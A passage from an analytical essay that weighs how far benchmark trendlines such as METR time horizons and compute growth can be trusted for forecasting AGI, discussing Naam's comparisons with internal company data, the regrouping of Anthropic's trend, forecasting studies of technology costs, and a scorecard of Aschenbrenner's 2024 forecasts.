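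The right success threshold depends on how much harm a failure does. The reader who misjudged the linear axis makes a sounder point about this. A 50% success rate is extremely useful to a programmer who checks each result and discards the bad ones, but a disaster for a company whose AI sends its work straight to customers.

### From all tasks to the messier half

Kwa and colleagues listed several ways METR's tasks are easier than real work. A computer scores every answer, no other people or programs are involved, resources are rarely limited, a single mistake seldom ruins the attempt, and little changes unless the model changes it. They turned such differences into 16 "messiness factors", used them to rate every task that takes a person at least a minute, and plotted the messier and tidier halves separately.

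No model in the 2025 paper succeeded on more than 30% of the messier half of the tasks. Witkin argues in Transformer that this should have been METR's main result, because those tasks are closest to what software engineers do. He thinks the benchmark would then have had far less influence, and he is probably right.

But this redrawing also changes the unit. The main chart shows the task length at which a model succeeds half the time, while the messy-half chart shows an average success rate over tasks of many lengths. If the messier tasks also take longer, part of the low score reflects their length. The argument for imminent AGI also relies on fast improvement, which a low score on one date does not rule out.

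The 30% figure is also out of date. According to *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026), OpenAI reported in November 2026 that agents completed 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks without human help. The tasks came from its own employees' work, which is messier than a benchmark. Results varied widely by type of work. Agents succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed 75% of complex coding tasks for inference (running finished models).

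These tasks differ from METR's, so the 46% can't be added to the 2025 plot. It does show that models can now score above 30% on messy work of a few hours. Their weakness is now in work that calls for judgment, such as designing evaluations, where METR rates even the best models as borderline. Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist quoted by Newsroom America, welcomed METR's more open-ended tests and was not surprised that models fall short on them.

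### From benchmark tasks to real work

Ramez Naam, a futurist and science-fiction writer who forecast the solar power boom early, went further and replaced the benchmark. He had already argued against a runaway acceleration in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* (2026). In November, he compared the horizons implied by forecasters' charts with records of how well models perform on work inside two AI companies. His OpenAI figures come from the company's *Research acceleration* (2026), published on 18 November, and his Google figures come from the documentation for its model Gemini 4 Argon.

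METR has not measured every model, so Naam starts from a model's score on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which closely tracks the logarithm of the time horizon. He converts the score into an estimated METR horizon at 80% success, then divides that estimate by the model's 80% horizon on the company's own work.

| Estimate compared with real work | Multiple of OpenAI's horizon | Multiple of Google's horizon |
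|---|---|---|
| Horizon implied by the ECI score of the matching model | 33 | 41 |
| Horizon implied for the leading model on 1 September 2026 (26.7 hours) | 133 | 177 |
| The scenario *AI 2027* | 111 | 114 |

Dividing 26.7 hours by 133 and by 177 gives internal horizons of about 12 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google. Naam adds that OpenAI's figure grew much more slowly between June and October than either METR's trend or *AI 2027* would predict. He concludes that the famous charts mislead people about both how capable AI is and how fast it is improving.

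He lists three objections that people have raised, including that the ECI might not be the ideal measure. This is a serious problem for the larger ratios. METR's direct measurements in November reached 27 hours at 50% success, which suggests roughly 4.5 to 7 hours at 80%. Naam's converted figure for 80% is 26.7 hours, some four to six times as long. The estimate based on METR's measurement is 22 to 34 times OpenAI's 12 minutes. The headline figure of 33 therefore looks reasonable, but much of the 133 comes from the conversion.

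Another objection is that Anthropic may be far ahead of OpenAI and Google. Matching each company with its own model largely avoids this problem, which is another reason to prefer the smaller ratios. Nobody outside Anthropic can check whether its models do better on real work, because the company has not published comparable data. Naam calls this lack of disclosure irresponsible for a company that expects AI to double its pace of progress soon.

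The objection about impossible tasks is the most damaging to an 80% threshold. Benchmark designers try to choose feasible tasks, but an employee may ask for an analysis of data that doesn't exist, or for a speed-up that no code could achieve. If 10% of requests are impossible, a model has to succeed at 89% of the others to reach 80% overall. For the invented model above, that cuts the 80% horizon from 26 minutes to 12. If 15% are impossible, the horizon falls to 5 minutes, and if 20% are impossible, even a nearly perfect model can't reach 80%.

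The 80% threshold also makes Naam's gap look larger than it would at 50%. Suppose the 46% success rate on two-to-four-hour tasks refers to human hours and to the same kind of work as the 12-minute figure. A curve through both points then reaches 50% at about two hours, roughly 11 times the 80% horizon, while the ratio on METR's tasks is only about five. Naam's 33-fold gap would therefore shrink to about 15-fold at 50% success, which is still large. The higher ratio suggests that real work differs from benchmarks partly because models fail more of the short, easy-looking jobs.

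His claim about slow growth has a different weakness, because employees choose which tasks to give the agents. In September, an earlier *Research acceleration* report (2026) from OpenAI described agents handling increasingly complex tasks and succeeding more often. If researchers hand over harder tasks as models improve, the measured horizon can stay nearly flat while the models get much better. METR avoids this problem by using a fixed set of tasks.

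The same September report announced that OpenAI had built an automated "research intern" that could carry out well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. This does not necessarily contradict a horizon of 12 minutes, because the intern works under human direction and the announcement gives no success rate. Fortune (2026) reported that more than half of the successful tasks that took agents four to eight hours needed at least one human intervention. A company can truthfully say that the same agents handle tasks of minutes or of days, depending on how much help and how many failures it allows.

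### Without the trend lines, or with other groups of models

The chart in METR's November assessment of Anthropic plots the company's public and unreleased models on a variant of the ECI, and the trend becomes about twice as steep after October 2025. That factor of two matters because Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold at progress twice as fast as the best sustained rate before AI contributed much. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, judged that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold, and wrote that a naive extrapolation in which the acceleration compounds implies superintelligence within a year.

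dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, a page on the forum LessWrong, worried that METR's trend lines framed the data too strongly, and had Claude Opus 5.5 redraw the chart in several ways. One version has no lines at all. Others show only public models, only the Opus family, or only the largest type of model Anthropic had at the time.

Without the lines, a sudden jump when the larger Mythos models arrived looks about as natural a reading of the chart as a steady acceleration. The difference matters for forecasts. If a score rises by 15 points a year and the target is 60 points away, reaching it takes four years. A single jump of 5 points shortens that by four months, while doubling the slope shortens it by two years.

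In its assessment, METR argues against a jump alone, and dprkay accepts that. A jump combined with a slope 1.63 times the old one fits the points quite well, and the figure becomes 1.69 if the change begins ten weeks after the first version of Mythos Preview. Either figure would put Anthropic below its twofold threshold. But both are well within METR's interval of 1.3 to 3, so the redrawing is consistent with METR's estimate, and the chart can't settle whether Anthropic has crossed the threshold.

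Regrouping can also make the trend steeper. Without the Mythos models, the recent Opus models gain 34.8 points a year, compared with 27 to 29 for the Mythos line. If both trends continued, the lines would soon cross, so at least one has to bend. dprkay suggests that Opus may be catching up because Anthropic can now train it on Mythos outputs, though this seems to explain only part of the difference.

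Anyone who tries this many groupings will find some that support the story they prefer, particularly with so few models and such wide error bars. dprkay acknowledges this and lists the possibility that the whole pattern is noise that happens to match people's expectations.

In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a page of short posts begun in 2024, nostalgebraist splits the data by company and finds that the 2024 acceleration in the overall ECI trend came from OpenAI. Anthropic's models showed no such change until late 2025, when their slope also roughly doubled. Each company sped up once, and whichever was ahead set the overall trend, so the leading edge of the industry hasn't doubled its pace twice to reach four times its old rate.

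nostalgebraist asks why the Anthropic speed-up shouldn't be the same one OpenAI had earlier, when it began large-scale reinforcement learning for reasoning. Nobody credited coding agents with the 2024 acceleration, since the agents of that time weren't good enough. If the two have the same cause, the doubling is a one-time gain and Cotra's compounding extrapolation loses its basis.

Splitting the data by company leaves only a handful of points on each line, and two changes of similar size can have different causes. METR had internal evidence for attributing most of the recent speed-up to AI, but Anthropic's redactions leave outsiders to argue from the shape of the chart, which fits both explanations.

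### Parodies

In the webcomic xkcd's "Extrapolating", a man shows a bride a graph of her husbands, none yesterday and one today, and projects that she will have more than four dozen by late next month. Marcus's version is the "trillion pound baby fallacy". A baby that doubles in weight in its first four months won't keep doubling every four months until college age. If a 7.5-pound newborn did, it would pass a trillion pounds at age 12.

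Both jokes show that a trend won't necessarily continue just because it has begun. Marcus aimed his at people who assumed that METR's time horizons would double indefinitely, and at a projection that Anthropic's revenue would reach $2 trillion in 2030. He quotes another joke in which AI's time horizon reaches 580 times the age of the universe.

The jokes extrapolate a long way from very little data. The bride has two data points, and a straight line fits any two points perfectly. The baby has doubled once, and reaching the joke's forecast would take 36 more doublings. METR's horizons doubled almost 15 times between GPT-2 and Mythos Preview, and going from 16 hours to a working month would take fewer than four more doublings. Reaching 580 times the age of the universe would take about 52. Someone can reject that last forecast as absurd and still find the working month plausible.

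The parodies also use quantities whose limits everyone knows. We expect the baby to stop doubling in weight because we have seen other babies grow up, and a few more months of weighing would show the slowdown. Nobody has watched another AI industry mature, so we can't use the comparison to estimate whether the limit for AI is two doublings away or twenty. Marcus does offer reasons for a limit, including shortages of energy and chips, training aimed at the benchmark, and methods that may not work where a computer can't check the answer. The debate should focus on these claims, and each would need evidence of when it will start to slow the trend.

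## Trust the trendlines: the argument from past success

Most critics who redraw AI charts accept that the lines have been fairly straight so far. Defenders of the charts answer that people who expected such lines to bend have usually been wrong. Leopold Aschenbrenner makes the best-known version of this argument in Situational Awareness. He writes that the few people who saw GPT-4 coming were scoffed at, but "all they did was trust the trendlines". He concludes from the past decade that one should never bet against deep learning, the use of large neural networks that underlies modern AI.

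Written out, the argument has four premises:

1. The trend has held for years.
2. People who predicted that it would hit a wall were repeatedly wrong.
3. Nobody knows of a specific obstacle that will stop it soon.
4. Without such an obstacle, the burden of proof lies on whoever expects a break.

The conclusion is that we should expect the trend to continue. The trend could still break next year even if all four premises are true, so the argument shows at most that continuation is more likely than a break.

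### The MATH forecasts

Aschenbrenner's best example is MATH, a benchmark of 12,500 competition problems that Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues (2021) introduced in *Measuring Mathematical Problem Solving With the MATH Dataset*. The best models of the time solved about 5% of the problems. In August 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, who helped create MATH, commissioned professional forecasters to predict the best scores on four benchmarks as of 30 June 2022. He reviews their accuracy in *AI forecasting two years in*.

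| Benchmark | Forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| MATH | 12.7% | 50.3% |
| MMLU, exam questions from high school to professional level | 57.1% | 67.5% |
| Something Something v2, recognising actions in videos | 73.0% | 75.3% |
| CIFAR-10, with images altered to fool the model | 70.4% | 66.6% |

The forecasters had not expected MATH scores to pass 50% until 2025. Steinhardt was surprised too, and he suspected that most researchers would have guessed even lower. But the forecasters were too optimistic about the last benchmark, the only one of the four that tests how well a model resists deliberate interference.

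The MATH record came from Minerva, a Google language model with extra training on mathematical text. Google released the result on the day the forecasts closed. A day earlier, the record was about 7%, and the forecast of 12.7% would have looked too high. Nobody could have predicted 50% by drawing a line through earlier MATH scores.

Larger model size explains only a small part of the jump from 7% to 50%. According to figures in *Forecasting ML benchmarks in 2023*, a medium-sized Minerva solved about 28% of the problems when it gave one answer to each, and about 43% when it gave many answers and the researchers took the most common one. Making the model 8.7 times bigger added only another 7 percentage points. At that rate, the model would have had to grow more than 500,000-fold to produce the whole jump through size alone.

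Hendrycks and colleagues had made a similar point, writing that if scaling trends continued, it would be impractical to reach strong mathematical reasoning just by making models bigger, and that the field would probably need new algorithms. The passage extrapolated a trend and was largely right about model size, though Aschenbrenner quotes it as an example of misplaced pessimism. Hardly anyone foresaw that better methods would arrive in little more than a year.

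MATH is therefore strong evidence against assuming that a known weakness will last, but weaker evidence for extrapolating trends. Aschenbrenner reasonably replies that individual discoveries look random while their combined effect grows steadily, so a long-run trend in algorithmic progress already allows for surprises like Minerva. But that reply relies on the trend in algorithmic progress rather than the trend in MATH scores, and a forecaster in 2021 would have had to know which to trust.

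### Choosing which trend to extend

The philosopher Nelson Goodman showed in the 1950s that past observations can't settle this by themselves. A stone is "grue" if it is green and first examined before 2030, or if it is blue and not examined before then. Every emerald examined so far is both green and grue. If we extend the first pattern, we expect emeralds dug up in 2031 to be green, but if we extend the second, we expect them to be blue.

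Forecasters face the "grue" problem even with ordinary words. Anyone predicting MATH scores in 2021 had at least three sensible trends to choose from: MATH scores had barely moved, larger models gained only slowly, and scores on other benchmarks had sometimes risen very fast. On LAMBADA, a test of guessing the last word of a passage, the best score had gone from 7.3% to 49% within a year. Only someone who picked the third trend would have predicted a score close to 50%.

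"Trust the trendlines" gives no help with that choice. People who say it usually know by then which line turned out to be right.

Goodman himself answered that we prefer "green" because people have used it in many successful predictions. He called such words *entrenched*. If he was right, a forecaster extending an exponential trend in AI should ask how accurate such extrapolations have been in other fields. Researchers have tested this for the costs of dozens of technologies.

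### What happened to other technologies

Nagy, Farmer and colleagues (2013), in *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress*, collected cost data for 62 technologies, including transistors, solar panels, beer and many industrial chemicals. They tested six formulas by *hindcasting*, which means fitting a formula to the data up to some past date and checking its forecast against what happened next. A generalised Moore's law, in which cost falls by a constant percentage each year, forecast almost as well as the best one. The worst forecasts came from a formula with an extra variable, although it had fitted the past data very well.

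Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, worked out how large the errors of such forecasts should be. They treat the logarithm of a technology's cost as a *random walk with drift*:

*y*ₜ = *y*ₜ₋₁ + μ + *n*ₜ

Here *y* is the natural logarithm of the cost, μ is the drift, or average yearly change, and *n* is a random shock. Shocks in this model are permanent, so if costs are unusually high this year, next year's forecast starts from the higher level, and the series does not tend to return to the old line.

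The typical error of a forecast *τ* years ahead is then

*K* × √(*τ* + *τ*²/*m*)

where *K* is the size of a typical yearly shock and *m* is the number of yearly changes in the record. The first term under the root comes from new shocks piling up. The second comes from having estimated the drift slightly wrong, and it catches up with the first when the forecast reaches as far ahead as the record reaches back.

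For solar panels, Farmer and Lafond had 33 yearly changes, with a drift of −0.10 and a typical shock of 0.15. Applying the formula to the 2013 price of $0.82 per watt gives the third column below. The last column also allows for runs of good and bad years, which they had to include to match the errors they observed.

| Years ahead | Central forecast | 95% range, independent shocks | 95% range, shocks in runs |
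|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $0.74 | $0.55 to $1.00 | $0.55 to $1.00 |
| 5 | $0.50 | $0.25 to $1.01 | $0.20 to $1.25 |
| 10 | $0.30 | $0.10 to $0.87 | $0.07 to $1.26 |
| 17 | $0.15 | $0.03 to $0.67 | $0.02 to $1.13 |

After 17 years the price has probably fallen a great deal, but the forecast is vague about how much, and there is about a 5% chance that the price is higher than at the start.

Farmer and Lafond's work supports trusting trendlines, because they found that breaks do happen but are too rare and too small to make extrapolation useless. They also mention that experts who forecast without it underestimated the cost of nuclear power in the United States by a factor of about three for several decades.

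The results give less support to forecasts about AI, because technologies that improve faster also have larger shocks. A typical yearly shock to the price of solar panels is about 16%. For DNA sequencing, the fastest-improving technology in the data, it is a factor of 2.3. Suppose that training compute grows by 0.5 orders of magnitude (OOMs) a year, that a forecaster has ten years of data, and that a typical shock is a factor of two, or 0.3 OOMs. The central forecast is then growth of 2 OOMs over four years. The typical error is 0.3 × √(4 + 1.6), or 0.71 OOMs, so the 95% range runs from about 0.6 to 3.4 OOMs, or from a fourfold to a 2,500-fold increase. Aschenbrenner's range for compute over about the same period is 2 to 3 OOMs.

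The studies also excluded some technologies. Farmer and Lafond began with 66 and dropped 13 that showed no statistically significant improvement, among them crude oil, refined sugar and nuclear electricity. That makes sense in a study of improving technologies, but a forecaster in the middle of a trend doesn't know which group her technology will end up in. Nagy and colleagues required at least ten years of records, which ruled out any product that looked promising for four years and then disappeared. Even among the technologies that remained, progress more than a decade ahead tended to be somewhat slower than forecast.

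Some trends in AI have also been forgotten. In 2018, OpenAI reported that the compute used in the largest training runs was doubling every 3.4 months, but lists of trends that people should have trusted seldom include it.

### Whether a line needs a mechanism

In the general form of Moore's law, cost depends only on time. Wright's law is older and relates cost to how much of the product people have made so far, because manufacturers learn by doing. The two laws describe very different causes, yet Nagy and colleagues found that they predicted almost equally well. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017) found that they also usually make similar errors, so when one law's forecast is too high, the other's is generally too high by a similar amount.

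The reason is that total production also tends to grow exponentially. Each doubling of production brings the same percentage fall in cost, so if production doubles on a regular schedule, cost also falls steadily over time. The two laws give different forecasts only when the growth rate of production changes.

A product's total output might double every three years while its cost falls by about 10% a year. If total output then starts doubling every six years, Moore's law still predicts that the cost will fall by about 63% over the next decade, while Wright's law predicts a fall of 39%. A forecaster could not have determined from the earlier data which figure to use.

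A trendline can therefore predict well for years without anyone knowing the mechanism, as long as the inputs behind it keep growing together. In AI, training compute, research staff, data and spending have all risen together. About three-quarters of the recent growth in training compute came from bigger budgets, so that trend depends on companies continuing to raise their spending rather than simply on the passage of time. Companies spend more partly because they believe the trend will continue. This belief can sustain the trend for longer than critics expect, but a loss of confidence among investors could end it.

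### The record of the sceptics

Many people have claimed that deep learning would never do some particular thing and soon turned out to be wrong. One of them wrote AGI Friday's *Retrospective Book Review*, about a reading group that read Situational Awareness in 2025. He admits that he thought of language models as parrots until shortly before ChatGPT. His intuition is still that AI won't replace remote workers on Aschenbrenner's schedule, but he notes that he had the same intuition about many things that then happened.

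But Aschenbrenner's claim that sceptics are always wrong mostly fits those who said that neural networks could never reason or do mathematics. Sceptics who worked out what a trend would cost have a good record. Lohn and Musser, for example, correctly predicted the end of OpenAI's 2018 compute trend because continuing it would soon have cost as much as the entire output of the United States. Aschenbrenner's own forecast of slower growth after the early 2030s relies on the same kind of reasoning.

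The third premise, that no specific obstacle is known, is also weaker than it sounds. Aschenbrenner himself names one, the shortage of training text. Even if that shortage turns out to be easy to get around, an obstacle nobody has identified yet may not be.

The burden of proof should depend on how far ahead the forecast goes. A rule of thumb from the astrophysicist J. Richard Gott assumes that we are equally likely to be observing a trend at any point in its life. If it has lasted *n* years, the chance that it lasts at least another *k* is then *n* / (*n* + *k*). A trend that has lasted 14 years has a 93% chance of lasting one more year and an 80% chance of lasting another three and a half, which is about how far ahead Aschenbrenner was looking in 2024. Its chance of lasting another 14 years is 50%. The rule doesn't account for what we know about AI, so it is only a starting point, but it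 favours the trend over short periods. Aschenbrenner's forecast also needs several trends to hold at once, which is less likely than one trend holding unless they all depend on the same cause.

### Trends against expert intuition

Defenders can make the more modest claim that extending trends has been more accurate than expert intuition, and a fair amount of evidence supports this.

In a 2022 tournament that Steinhardt describes, generalist forecasters with strong track records were initially 95% confident that the best MATH score in 2024 would be no higher than 55%. It reached 69.6% by June 2023. AI researchers' forecasts in surveys have also been moving closer to those of the trend-followers. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a RAND report drafted mainly by language models and checked by its human authors, notes that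 the median forecast for when machines will outperform people at every task moved 13 years earlier, to 2047, between two surveys held a year apart. If forecasters keep revising in the same direction, they probably should have revised further the first time.

Cotra had a similar experience in 2026, although she expects fast progress. In *Hurtling through 2026* (Planned Obsolescence, 2026), she revisits her January predictions, one of which was that no AI would get a paper into a top mathematics journal that year. After AI had proved dozens of obscure theorems, she first thought this prediction had clearly failed, then decided the case was more ambiguous.

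The largest test so far is a survey of 421 people, most of them early in AI careers, who forecast the state of AI at the end of 2025. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* gives the results:

| Measure | When they forecast | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench, machine-learning research | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-Bench Verified, software repairs | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
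| Cybench, cybersecurity contests | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld, using a computer | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath, very hard mathematics | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
| Yearly revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |

They did well on most of the benchmarks. Their worst benchmark miss was Cybench, and Epoch AI thinks this was partly because some of them reasoned from how hard the test seemed instead of extending the existing trend. For revenue, many did extend a trend of two- to threefold growth a year, but revenue grew about 4.8-fold.

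Other evidence gives less support to the idea that people always underestimate AI. Open Philanthropy (2023) reviewed forecasts it had commissioned from the platform Metaculus in 2019 and found only weak, inconclusive signs of bias, if anything towards expecting faster progress than occurred.

Experts also improve when they have to give numbers. In July 2022 Steinhardt forecast the MATH and MMLU records for the following June, and both results fell near the middle of his range. He used overall trends and a list of improvements that researchers were likely to make, such as better-trained models and better ways of choosing among many answers. The comparison between trends and experts is a little unfair to experts, because the intuitions that did so badly were mostly casual remarks. An expert who uses a trend can do better than either the trend or a hunch alone.

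### From more compute to more capable models

The steadiest trends in AI are in the inputs to models, such as compute, so forecasting AGI from them means inferring capabilities in several steps. More compute reliably makes a model better at predicting text, so the model tends to assign a higher probability to the right answer to an exam question. But its score depends on whether that answer is more probable than the wrong ones, which is much harder to predict.

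Suppose a small model assigns a probability of 2% to the right answer to a multiple-choice question and 1% to the most tempting wrong answer. A larger model assigns them 4% and 5%. It doubles the probability of the right answer, as a smooth scaling law might lead us to expect, but gets the question wrong. Such reversals partly cancel out over thousands of questions, but each conversion still weakens the link between compute and the final score.

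A smooth trendline can also support a pessimistic reading. Forethought's *The Scaling Paradox* takes the shallow slope of OpenAI's 2020 scaling-law charts as a sign that language models scale badly, because each small improvement needs a huge increase in resources. A defender of the trendline argument can accept this and reply that companies have found the improvements worth paying for. That is true so far, but the forecast then depends on what customers will pay as well as on the scaling law.

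### Scoring the 2024 forecasts

Aschenbrenner deserves credit for giving dates and numbers that others can check. Several people have done so, with these results:

| Forecast | Outcome | Kind |
|---|---|---|
| Training compute grows by 0.5 OOMs a year, or 1.2 OOMs from March 2023 to July 2025 | Grok 4 used 1.4 OOMs more than GPT-4 | Input |
| A cluster equal to about 300,000 H100 chips by mid-2025 | The largest known training clusters had 100,000 to 150,000 | Input |
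| About $300 billion of AI investment in 2025 | Four companies planned about $320 billion, not all of it for AI | Input |
| AI revenue of $100 billion a year by mid-2026 | $60 billion at best in March 2026 | Use |
| GPQA, a test of PhD-level science, falls within a generation or two | GPT-5 scored 88.4%, against about 80% for experts | Capability |
| Models can do an AI researcher's work by the end of 2027 | Still open | Capability |

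A reader who checked the numbers against public data in June 2025 concluded that compute, algorithms and unhobbling were each adding roughly half an order of magnitude (OOM) a year, as Aschenbrenner had predicted. The evidence on compute is reasonably good, although recent models from OpenAI and Anthropic were a third to half an OOM below the predicted trendline and xAI's Grok 3 was about a third of an OOM above it.

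The other two parts of that check are much weaker. The reader estimated 0.2 to 0.8 OOMs a year for algorithms and 0.2 to 0.9 for unhobbling, ranges so wide that Aschenbrenner's figure was very likely to fall within them. The reader also estimated the algorithmic gain by multiplying published improvements together, a method that Gundlach and colleagues showed can overstate the real gain.

In March 2026 someone else used Anthropic's Claude to grade the whole essay series, with two rounds of criticism from Google's Gemini. The person supplied the prompts and the framing, and Claude wrote the assessment, which called revenue the clearest miss. A commenter thought this was harsh, since the figure was within a factor of two and mid-2026 had not yet arrived, and the person softened the wording. Aschenbrenner expected revenue to double every six months, so the shortfall amounts to about four and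 a half months of growth. An AI's grade is no worse than a person's if readers can check the evidence, but Anthropic has an obvious commercial interest in the story Claude was grading.

*Aschenbrenner's Receipts* (2026), a scorecard on a personal blog with evidence up to May 2026, divides the forecasts by subject. Most of the technology and infrastructure forecasts had come true or were on track, including the prediction that electricity would limit American data centres more than chips would. Most of the political forecasts had not: the government had not merged the AI companies into a national project, Congress had not provided trillions of dollars, and export controls had become looser.

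This difference is to be expected if the method works for quantities with a long numerical history, since there was no trendline for what Congress would do. The hits on investment and power are also less surprising than they look, because companies order chips and plan power plants years ahead. The scorecard's author thinks that someone who read chip analysts and investor presentations could have predicted most of them, although Aschenbrenner was often months ahead of the consensus and combined them into one story with dates.

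The capability forecasts are the ones that matter for AGI, and few can be scored so far. The GPQA forecast clearly succeeded, but largely because of reasoning models, which Aschenbrenner had foreseen but could not have dated by counting OOMs. AGI Friday asks whether he would be vindicated if the whole jump by 2027 came from unhobbling. His forecast would be vindicated, but that would be a weak reason to trust the compute trendline next time.

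Accurate benchmark forecasts also don't show that the forecaster is right about AGI. In Epoch AI's survey, people who expected machines to outperform workers at every task by 2030 predicted benchmark scores about as well as people who expected it later. Both groups could see the same trendlines, but they disagreed about what a high score would mean outside the test.

By December 2026 the evidence on inputs was less clear than a year earlier. Grok 4, from July 2025, was still the largest training run on Epoch AI's 2026 list, and Aschenbrenner's line had risen another 0.7 OOMs since then. Companies now disclose so little that one of them may well have trained a larger model without outsiders knowing.

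On capability, his date is 13 months away and no longer looks far-fetched. At the pace METR reported in November, the longest 50% time horizon would grow from 27 hours to a working month around September 2027, in time for his deadline. The 80% horizon would reach a working month in the spring or early summer of 2028. If models now succeed half the time on two-hour jobs inside a company, as OpenAI's figures roughly suggest, they would succeed half the time on month-long jobs in the autumn of 2028. That assumes success on real work improves as fast as it does on METR's tasks, which Naam's comparison gives reason to doubt. Someone who trusts the trendline completely still has to decide which of these horizons describes an AI researcher's job.
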